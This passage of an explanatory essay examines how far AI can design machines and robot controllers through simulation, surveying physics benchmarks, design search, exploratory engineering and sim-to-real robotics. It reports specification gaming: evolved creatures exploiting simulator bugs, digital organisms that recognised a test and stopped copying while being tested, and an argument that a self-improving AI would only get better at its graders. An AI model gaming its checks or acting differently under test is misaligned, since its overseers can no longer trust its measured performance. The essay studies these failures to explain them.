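Video generators come closer to a general-purpose world model, because they train on recordings of all sorts of events. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, gave six of them, including Google's Veo 3.1, the opening frame of a real experiment with two objects. In one experiment, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps and should reach the bottom together. Comparing one object with the other means that nobody has to know the video's scale or frame rate. For most of the experiments the score is

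1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are two quantities that should be equal, such as the blocks' arrival times. No generator averaged more than 0.42, even though the researchers first discarded videos in which the motion was grossly wrong. In a single video, 0.42 would mean that one block took almost four times as long as the other. All six scored about 0.8 for visual quality, and larger networks were no better at the physics.

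*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 40 tasks that covered more of physics. The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Every generator did well when water only had to settle at the same level in connected vessels, scoring 93 to 99. For a falling object, whose distance should grow with the square of the time, the average score was 27 and the highest was 35. All eight scored zero for physics on a task in which ice with a stone frozen inside it melts in water. Some low scores reflect videos that never clearly showed the required event. The scoring seems sound, since animations with correct physics averaged 97.5.

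In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the generator Seedance 2.5 scored above 90 for following instructions but only about 30 for mechanics and conservation laws. No other generator they tested did better on the mechanics.

Other tests give different numbers, partly because they measure physics in different ways. Physics-IQ compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. According to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), the best of 17 models scored 45.5% on its corrected version in September 2026. But *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) shows that visibly worse videos can score higher on Physics-IQ, because a generator whose videos vary little between attempts loses fewer points when compared with a single recording. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.69 and 0.68 for physics and at least 0.95 for showing the right objects. In that test,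 a language model answers questions about each video, and Gao and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 got only 64.6% of such physics questions right.

The training data is probably part of the problem, because videos don't record how heavy things are, and many are cartoons, in slow motion or full of special effects. Whatever the cause, nobody could safely use these generators to check whether a machine will work.

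### Language models

Language models know far more physics, probably because textbooks and papers state the laws outright. Published scores had understated this knowledge. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. In three sets of problems from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent mistakes came from faulty questions or faulty marking. One marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the listed answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

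After researchers corrected the benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, up from 47.3%, and 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, up from 32.3%. The scores before and after don't cover exactly the same problems, because the researchers dropped questions they couldn't repair. But even before any repairs, the model scored 82.6% on the CritPt problems they checked, so most of the rise on CritPt came from better marking.

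Models that also accept images are much weaker at judging physics from video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them simulated videos, some of which broke the laws of motion. The best was right 67% of the time, and most did little better than guessing.

An AI can calculate how long a part takes to fall from an equation, or write and run a solver for a harder case, without having to picture the fall. This is easier on benchmark problems than in real work, because the problems supply every quantity the answer depends on. *PhysMent* (2026) is more realistic. It places language models in a simulated world with 26 tools, where they have to decide what to measure.

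## Searching for a design inside a simulation

A simulator predicts how one design will perform, so finding a good design means trying many. A search program repeatedly proposes a design, simulates it, scores the result, and uses the score to decide what to propose next.

*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem, which is to design a chip that uses tiny rings, tuned by electric heaters, to send four wavelengths of light to four different outputs. Separating the wavelengths better may use more power or disturb the neighbouring channels, so the score has to weigh several goals against each other. There are too many possible designs to try them all. In another of the paper's tasks, each of 6,000 sites may have a hole or not, which allows about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ combinations.

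### Ways to search

Gradient-based search calculates how the score would change if each number in the design changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves the score. Finding these rates of change, or slopes, by varying one number at a time would take one extra simulation per number, so a shape described by 10,000 numbers would need 10,000. The adjoint method works backwards from the score through the equations and finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of one extra simulation. This makes gradient-based search very fast on large, smooth problems. But it stops at the nearest peak, even if a higher one exists elsewhere, and it can't use a pass-or-fail rule, which has no slope to follow.

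Evolutionary search works like animal breeding. A program copies designs, changes the copies at random, scores them with a fitness function, and lets the highest scorers supply most of the next generation (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). It doesn't need slopes, which measure how the score responds to small changes in a design, so it works with any simulator. Random changes can also move the search past a mediocre design that no small change would improve. But evolving a population of 1,000 designs for 1,000 generations takes a million simulations.

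A search driven by a language model usually proposes far fewer designs and uses much more computation on each. The model reads the specification, writes the design as code, runs the simulator, and reads the results and error messages before revising the design. It can draw on textbook knowledge to replace the whole concept instead of adjusting it. It can also write a gradient-based or evolutionary search program to make the fine adjustments.

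### How well AI agents design

Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of language model and agent software on 26 tasks, all about controlling light. In 16 tasks the agent had to come up with its own design, and in the other 10 it had to recreate a published device from the paper describing it. Agents had about two hours per task and a limited number of trial evaluations. To pass, a design had to obey every physical and manufacturing rule and reach at least 95% of each performance target.

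OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 0.474, on a scale where 0.5 means matching a task's reference value. It and two other models each passed only 5 of the 26 tasks, the most of any model. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for each of the 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met their targets.

Some failures came from the agents' own simplifications. In one task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon calibrated a heater in isolation and described the result as exact, although the official simulator included the heat that spreads among all 30 heated zones. A weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, improved only a little when given twice the time and 50% more trials, producing valid designs for six of the 16 open-ended tasks instead of three.

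These results probably understate what the models can do, because two hours is a short time to design a chip. Also, for each open-ended task, experts had confirmed only that a valid design existed, so some of the targets may be very hard to reach. But the designs passed only in simulation, and Momeni and colleagues warn that a passing design could still be hard to manufacture or behave differently in the laboratory.

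### Why search favours a simulator's mistakes

A stronger search would raise these scores, but it would also find more of the designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose a million designs are equally good, and the simulator scores each one with a random error whose standard deviation is s, so that about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than s. The design with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error, and on average it looks about 4.9s better than it is. The best of ten designs would look 1.5s too good, and the best of a billion 6.1s.

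Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is less severe when some designs really are better than others. If real quality also varies with a standard deviation of s, the top-scoring design out of a million scores about 6.9s above average, and half of that lead is real. The search has found a very good design, though it will perform worse than its score predicts. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, only a fifth of the lead is real.

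This arithmetic assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A bug can produce an error of hundreds of s for a few odd designs, and a long search is likely to find those designs.

### Creatures that exploited bugs

Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' first-hand accounts of such cases. They picked the most striking from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how searches go wrong but not how often.

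Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, in work he published in 1994. His simulator first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a simple spring, every step then multiplies the energy by

1 + (ω × Δt)²,

where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. When ω × Δt is 0.01, the energy takes about 6,900 steps to double, but for a spring that oscillates ten times faster it takes only 70. Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the false energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

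In later work on soft robots, the simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed those cells back out, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate across the floor. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for braking aircraft on a carrier deck and got almost perfect solutions suspiciously early. These solutions applied forces so large that the stored value overflowed to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

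William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model. The next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

A perfect simulator wouldn't prevent every failure, because the score can also leave out something the designer wants. When Sims rewarded simulated creatures for average speed over ten seconds, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, as real towers would. Another search produced a lens system that beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

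People caught all of these mistakes without a physical experiment, because the results were absurd. Sims fixed the bugs, and his creatures then evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. A superintelligence could presumably find many such bugs just by reading the code. Without a measurement, it is much harder to notice an error that leaves the design looking sensible, such as a wing's drag coming out 10% too low.

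### Remedies and their costs

A program can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each design's score. It might train five models separately and use the spread of their predictions to estimate the uncertainty. If a familiar design scores 100 ± 2 and an unusual one scores 110 ± 15, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 98 and 95, so the program picks the familiar design. This method takes five times the computation and is biased against new ideas. Models trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

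Checking the winning design with a second solver gives an unbiased score on average, provided the two solvers' errors are unrelated. The errors are often related, because both solvers may use the same turbulence formula or the same handbook value for a material. The second solver is usually slower, and it stops being an independent check if the search keeps submitting designs until one passes.

Charles Ofria ran into this problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. When he made the inputs match normal conditions, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test.

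*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI research. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself against tests inside a data centre would appear to approach superintelligence but would only be getting better at the tests. As evidence, he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accepted on one benchmark. His argument is strongest for skills such as running a company, where success depends on what other people want. It is weaker for designing machines, because known physical laws limit how far a good solver can go wrong.

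Physical tests are the most reliable remedy, and a few can be enough. Suppose again that the real quality of a million designs and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of s. The table shows the chosen design's average real quality if errors for different designs are unrelated and physical tests are exact.

| Method | Real quality above average |
|---|---|
| Build ten designs at random and keep the best | 1.5s |
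| Simulate a million and build the winner | 3.4s |
| Simulate a million, build the top ten and keep the best | 4.3s |
| Simulate a million, build the top 100 and keep the best | 4.6s |
| Simulate a million with no error and build the winner | 4.9s |

Most of the search happens in simulation, and testing ten designs recovers more than half of the performance lost to the simulator's errors. In practice, the top ten designs are often alike and share the same error, so it is better to build ten that differ from one another. The measurements can also be used to correct the simulator before the next search. These tests require laboratory access and time, which may be a day for a circuit board and years for a reactor.

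A designer who can't test anything can add a safety margin. Suppose a hook must hold 1,000 newtons, and a simulator's predictions of strength have a standard error of 5%. A designer who makes a single hook with a predicted strength of 1,100 newtons has a margin of two standard deviations, and about one such hook in 44 will be too weak.

The same margin fails if the hook was chosen for having the highest predicted strength among a million equally strong shapes. The prediction is then about 4.9 × 5%, or 24%, too high, so a hook predicted to hold 1,100 newtons really holds about 885. If the designer thickens it until the prediction is 1,350 newtons, it really holds about 1,090, which is enough. This larger margin covers the whole error, including the part that the search added, and the designer doesn't need to know the error's source. But the hook needs roughly a fifth more steel, and no reasonable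 margin would cover a bug like the one in Feldt's simulator.

### Choosing a design that is easy to predict

Many systems are impossible to predict in practice, as chaos and the worst-case theorems about density functional theory (DFT) show, but a designer only needs to find one that does the job and is easy to predict. Nobody can predict where a double pendulum will be in a minute, but an engineer who needs a swinging arm can leave out the second joint. Digital chips treat a wide range of voltages as a 1, so small errors in each transistor disappear at the next stage instead of adding up. Even if only one design in a trillion were predictable, a space of 10¹⁸⁰⁶ designs would contain 10¹⁷⁹⁴ predictable ones.

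Protein design supports this reply. *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 book on molecular machines, lists prediction and design in its contents as separate questions about protein folding. In 2003, David Baker's group made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature, seventeen years before AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. Natural proteins are often only just stable, but a designer can choose a sequence that strongly favours one shape. *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) describes computational protein design as now broadly accessible, though designing what a protein does is still a major challenge.

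However, a designer can't always choose a predictable system. A drug has to work in a human body that nobody designed. A rocket engine has to burn its fuel, which involves turbulence. In Tesla's turbine, much of the loss occurred outside the smooth, predictable flow between the disks.

The designer also has to know which designs are predictable, and that knowledge usually comes from measuring similar things. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* grants that an experienced engineer's new circuit board will often work the first time, but says this is because the behaviour of its chips is already extremely well known. Nanomachines don't yet have parts that are so well understood. An AI could therefore expect first-try success with new combinations of familiar parts much sooner than with unfamiliar parts. It might still succeed with unfamiliar parts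 if it could calculate their behaviour accurately and leave a wide margin for error.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler turned this way of thinking into a method for studying technology that nobody can build yet, which he calls exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him as saying that it resembles the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design but has a different purpose. Ordinary design leads to a product. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* defines success for an exploratory design as an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce.

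Exploratory engineering relies on well-tested physics and generous margins, and it sets a lower limit on what technology can do. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the same approach, excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new, and dramatic advances in weather forecasting because they would require new science. Learned models have since improved forecasts a great deal, so something the method excludes may still be possible.

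Its best-known success is in rocketry. In May 1903, according to the magazine Shaastra, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass).

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. With approximate modern exhaust speeds, the equation gives these results:

| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Full mass / empty mass |
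|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1 km/s | 12,000 |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3 km/s | 23 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 |

Reaching orbit is feasible with liquid fuels but not with gunpowder. This conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. If the exhaust from hydrogen and oxygen were 10% slower, the required mass ratio would rise only from 8.5 to 10.7. Drexler points out that early twentieth-century engineers could also estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures before anyone had the skills to build them. Dropping empty stages on the way up makes the ratio easier to achieve. Engineers who studied the question were therefore confident that rockets could reach orbit.

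Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) adds the example of Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites about 19 years before the real ones. A satellite 35,800 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Three of them can relay signals almost everywhere. Clarke could calculate the orbit from Newton's laws, but he pictured the satellite less accurately, as a space station with living quarters for a crew.

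Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. The successes show that the method can work when the physics is settled and the margin is large, but nobody has counted the failures, so we can't tell from them how reliable it is. When Drexler designed a solar sail at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he himself made small samples of the metal film in the laboratory to strengthen the case for it, according to *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (2015).

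Knowing that something is possible also gives little indication of when it will exist. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts most of Drexler's engineering but warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". Alan Turing described general-purpose computers only a few years before engineers built them. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes a slower case, quantum computing. Theorists began writing algorithms for quantum computers in the 1980s, but some thirty years later nobody could build a machine to run them.

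The method also cannot guarantee that a particular machine will work. Tsiolkovsky's equation allowed for many rockets that could reach orbit, but it did not cover valves, welds or fuel pressure. In December 1957, 54 years after he published it, the United States made its first attempt to launch a satellite. The Vanguard rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded.

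## Robots trained in simulation and what robots can do now

Robotics can test simulations more directly than most engineering can. A robot's controller is a program, usually a neural network, that reads the robot's sensors and sends commands to its motors many times a second. Researchers can run the same controller in a simulation and on the robot, and compare how often it succeeds. Nobody has to manufacture a new part between the two tests, so a large difference usually means that the simulation was inaccurate. When a rocket fails, by contrast, the cause may be a bad design or a manufacturing defect such as a bad weld.

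### Training a controller in simulation

Training usually takes place in a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid bodies move. At each step, which covers a few milliseconds or less, the engine finds which bodies are touching, calculates the forces between them and moves everything slightly. Contact is the hardest part. Real surfaces deform a little when they press together, but computing this takes too long, so many engines let two bodies overlap slightly and push them apart as if by a stiff spring. In their simple rule for friction, two surfaces start to slide when the sideways force exceeds μ times the force pressing them together, where μ is a number that depends on the two materials.

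A small error in μ can decide whether a robot holds an object or drops it. Suppose a gripper holds a 200-gram object, which weighs about 2 newtons, between two fingers. Each finger must press with at least

force = weight / (2 × μ).

If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5 in the simulation, 2 newtons from each finger are enough to hold the object, and the controller may learn to press with 2.5. If the real object is damp and μ is only 0.3, each finger needs to press with 3.3 newtons, so the object falls. Pressing with 5 newtons would be safe for a metal block but might crumple a full paper cup.

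The controller learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training is very fast because graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's controller to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics processor.

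Reinforcement learning is a search inside a simulator, so it can exploit the simulator's mistakes, as Karl Sims's swimming creatures did. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different friction, masses, motor strengths, delays and camera positions, and requires the controller to do well with all of them. A trick that works only at one exact value then fails on most of the robots. In the gripper example, training with μ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 would tend to produce a controller that presses with at least 3.3 newtons.

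Randomisation is a kind of safety margin, and it too has drawbacks. Very wide ranges can make the controller overcautious or prevent it from learning the task, while ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot. Randomising the engine's quantities also can't make up for an effect that the engine leaves out, such as the suction under a wet glass. A controller with a short memory can do better because it can estimate the conditions as it goes. If a foot has just slid further than usual, the ground is probably slippery, and the controller can shorten the robot's steps.

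Researchers then load the trained network onto the robot. When it works poorly, they can use measurements to calibrate the simulator. Motors are a common source of error because they respond late and imperfectly to commands. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues recorded a few minutes of a four-legged robot's real motors, trained a small network to imitate them, and put it in the simulator. Controllers trained in that simulator ran on the real robot without further adjustment.

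Researchers can also train the controller on real data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a method that continues reinforcement learning in simulation while using real demonstrations to keep the controller from drifting towards behaviour that works only in simulation. The researchers tested successive versions on the real robot during training, and versions that did better in simulation generally did better on the robot too. The simpler method of only imitating demonstrations worked poorly on precise tasks. A controller trained that way on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations inserted a peg successfully only 32.5% of the time.

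### OpenAI's robot hand and what followed

In the best-known early test of this approach, in 2018, OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. The training used about a hundred years of simulated practice, which took 50 hours to compute. OpenAI counted how many targets the hand reached, up to 50, before it dropped the block or got stuck. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. A controller trained without randomisation had a median of 0 on the real hand.

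In 2019 the same hand solved a Rubik's Cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The training program widened the range of random variation in the simulation as the controller improved. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%. These figures measure only dexterity, because a conventional program chose which face to turn. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

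The method did much better on robots that walk or fly. Joonho Lee and colleagues reported in 2020 that a four-legged robot trained only in simulation could cross mud, snow, rubble and running water, even though all the simulated ground was rigid. In 2023 a drone from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers trained its controller in simulation, after correcting the simulator with data from real flights. Both are good examples of a behaviour working the first time, but on machines that people had already built and measured.

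### Why walking transfers better than handling

To simulate walking, a physics engine mostly needs an accurate model of the robot's body, and the designers know its masses, lengths and motors well. The feet touch the ground in only a few places. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the controller detects the tilt within hundredths of a second and corrects it with the next step. A robot can also walk using only joint and balance sensors, which are easy to simulate.

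Handling an object involves things that the robot's designers know less about. Someone has to supply the object's weight, shape and friction, and a camera image of it that looks realistic. Each kind of difficult object adds its own problem:

- A towel can fold in countless ways and touch itself in many places, so the engine has to track thousands of points instead of one rigid body.
- A slippery object stays put until the force passes a threshold and then slides all at once, which leaves little time to correct the grip.
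- A small part may have to fit a hole with a fraction of a millimetre to spare, so an error that wouldn't matter to a foot makes it jam.

Handling skills learned in simulation can transfer directly to real robots, but still unreliably. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained a network to predict both a robot's next actions and what its camera would see, using about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. On a real arm, the network had an average success rate of 35% over ten trials per task. It still did better than the reference controllers that the researchers had trained on real demonstrations.

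Results on real robots are uneven in the same way, whatever the training data. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid running that model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The thread guides a bulb on its way out, but the bulb has to be lined up before it can be screwed in. The robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and managed a ziplock bag in 40%.

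Much of the recent progress in handling objects has come from recordings of real robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person remotely guides a robot through a task hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but robots learned both using only cameras. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations take ten hours. This would be a short delay for an AI that had a robot and someone to operate it, though it would recur with each new kind of task until the controller could generalise.

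Such controllers are often vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces these models to RT-2, which Google made in 2023 by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

### Planning with a world model

A robot can also choose its actions while it works, by using a world model to predict their results. Someone gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate, and a planning program then works through these steps:

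1. Propose several hundred possible movements at random.
2. Use the world model to predict the result of each.
3. Keep the movements whose results look most like the goal, propose new ones close to them, and repeat several times.
4. Carry out the best movement, look at the real scene, and start again.

Looking again after each movement is a form of feedback, so the world model only has to be accurate for a moment ahead.

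Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a well-known example. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to learn how scenes usually change. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. It predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of every pixel, which saves a lot of computation. Planning one movement took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video.

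The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. An earlier controller that learned by imitation succeeded in 15% and 10%. This is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from existing recordings and need little new physical data. But the tasks were simple, and the researchers helped by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages and by trying several camera positions to find one that worked.

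### Comparing scores in simulation and on the robot

Researchers can also compare controllers using a world model instead of a real robot. The controller sends an action to the world model, receives a predicted camera image, and responds to that image as if it were real. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight controllers this way, all of them already on a public ranking based on real robots. A language model judged the generated episodes, and the resulting ranking closely matched the public one. The whole comparison took 100 hours of graphics processor time.

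Most such studies report a correlation, which is 1 if the simulated scores rise in a perfectly straight line with the real ones. A high correlation doesn't mean that the two scores are close. *SimFoundry* (2026) ran controllers on real robots and in simulated copies of the same scenes, with these success rates:

| Task | Controller | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 100% | 34% |
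| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Putting away a marker | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| Putting away a marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Putting away a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 for the dishes and 0.92 for the marker, and the simulation never ranked a worse controller above a better one. But π0 dropped or misplaced the dishes two times in three in simulation and didn't fail once on the robot, so its simulated score was a poor estimate of its real success rate on that task.

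Other physics-based simulators have also underestimated real success, though usually by less. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two real scenes in simulation and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success across three types of controller. Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the correlation was 0.91 on three tasks, and the simulated and real scores were close. Agreement is worse on tasks that need precision. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for general handling, which fell to 0.74 when the researchers included precision tasks. Its controller put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but in none of the simulated ones.

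Learned simulators tend to make tasks too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested controllers on four tasks, both in a learned simulator and on a real robot, using the same 20 starting arrangements of objects in both settings for each task. The controllers scored slightly higher in the simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same tendency in both of the learned simulators it tested. One possible reason is that people mostly record successful attempts, so the training data contains few examples of objects slipping out of a gripper.

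A simulator that ranks controllers correctly is useful even if its absolute scores are wrong, just as a rough quantum calculation can show which of two catalysts is faster. An AI can use it to discard bad controllers without touching a robot, but not to determine whether the best one will work the first time. The good rankings also come from only a handful of controllers, many of them trained on real recordings. If an AI searched a million controllers for the one that scored highest in a learned simulator, it would probably find one that exploited the simulator's leniency.

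### What robots could do at the end of 2026

General-purpose language models became surprisingly good at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Williams reports that a week later an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The first attempts were poor, but the fifth was remarkably good. Astra learned by painting on real paper and correcting its mistakes, which was practical because brushstrokes are quick and paper is cheap.

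Astra could specify the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models had mostly given general instructions for another program to carry out. But it took seconds to work out each movement. Roboticists who spoke to Williams disagreed about what will come next. One thought a single large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Another expected robots to keep needing small onboard models, because large ones react too slowly to sudden changes and depend on an internet connection.

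Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. A humanoid robot might therefore use a language model to decide where to go and a fast controller, often trained in simulation, to keep its balance.

#### Tests in simulation

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

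GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. In the navigation episodes, every model always walked the robot to its goal. But only five of the models' 90 attempts to load a dishwasher left the dish in the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

An AI that can learn to operate an unfamiliar body from five practice runs wouldn't need a robotics team to write a controller for each job, which bears on whether it could build things unaided. Fitting a part onto a cart is also a small piece of assembly work. But all 100 episodes took place in simulation, so they don't show how often the AI would have succeeded on a real G1. In *SimFoundry* the real robot did better than the simulation every time, by 32 to 66 percentage points, but a different simulator could just as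 well overstate how a real robot would do.

Simulated tests also make it easy to try again. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the earlier Astra could study demonstrations of each task and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It reached 81.9% on the simulated part of *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 42 tasks. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a failure does no damage, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%.

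The same researchers tested Astra on eight kinds of real robot and found that it was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Repeated attempts helped less on these robots because of safety limits, wear on the hardware and the need to act in real time. Astra also had trouble checking whether an action had worked, and it couldn't reliably recover from irreversible actions.

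#### Tests on real robots

Success rates on real robots depend heavily on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 in a test with physical arms, and the firm is already adding harder tasks. In another test, Ember-0, the company XDOF has a two-armed robot try 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% on it, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot, and it also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

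On some of the hardest real-world tasks, the best language model succeeds in about one in ten attempts, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computation, or about 3 minutes and $12 per attempt.

Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' robot models, combines many tests into one index. On this index, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed older model doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hard tasks. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but failures at soft or precise tasks in 2026 are poor evidence about 2028. The cause of the jump is uncertain.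 Playground believes companies have begun training their language models specifically for robots. If so, the gains don't come from general intelligence alone.

#### A trial in car factories

Robots built for a particular job are much more reliable. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, 2026). In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into the right containers for the line with a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). Another Google model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

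This was a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, their length or the line's speed. Still, picking rigid parts from a jumbled bin in a working factory is real industrial work, and an AI that controlled such robots could keep an existing production line supplied.

Building an unfamiliar machine would be harder. People had already designed the brackets, the bins and the order of packing, and the robot repeated one kind of movement. A new machine might take a hundred different operations. If each succeeded 96% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, all hundred would succeed in only

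0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7% of attempts.

Raising that to 90% would require each operation to succeed about 99.9% of the time. A robot that noticed and undid its mistakes could succeed with a lower rate per operation, so Astra's trouble with checking its own work matters a lot. An AI wouldn't have to rely on humanoids, since it could pay people or automated laboratories to build things.

AI is also taking over some of the work of making simulators. Gasgoo reports that Google uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn real scenes into simulated training data and to analyse why robots failed. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra in a similar way. This shortens the time between a failed attempt and a better controller. Robots still have to make the failed attempts, but they can make them quickly. XDOF's six workstations complete all 480 trials of Ember-0 in a day.

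## Chips, fusion targets and spacecraft designed by simulation

When a robot's controller fails, researchers can often correct it and try again the same day. Most machines are harder to retry. A revised chip takes months to make, a fusion experiment destroys its target, and a Mars lander has only one chance to land. Engineers in these fields simulate as much as they can before they build, so their records show how often designs made mainly in simulation work the first time.

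### Checking a chip before manufacture

Chip designers describe a chip's behaviour in code, and software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Before they send the layout to a factory, engineers check it in several ways, which the industry calls verification:

- **Simulation** runs the code on test inputs and compares the outputs with those of a separate reference program.
- **Formal verification** proves that a stated property holds for every possible input.
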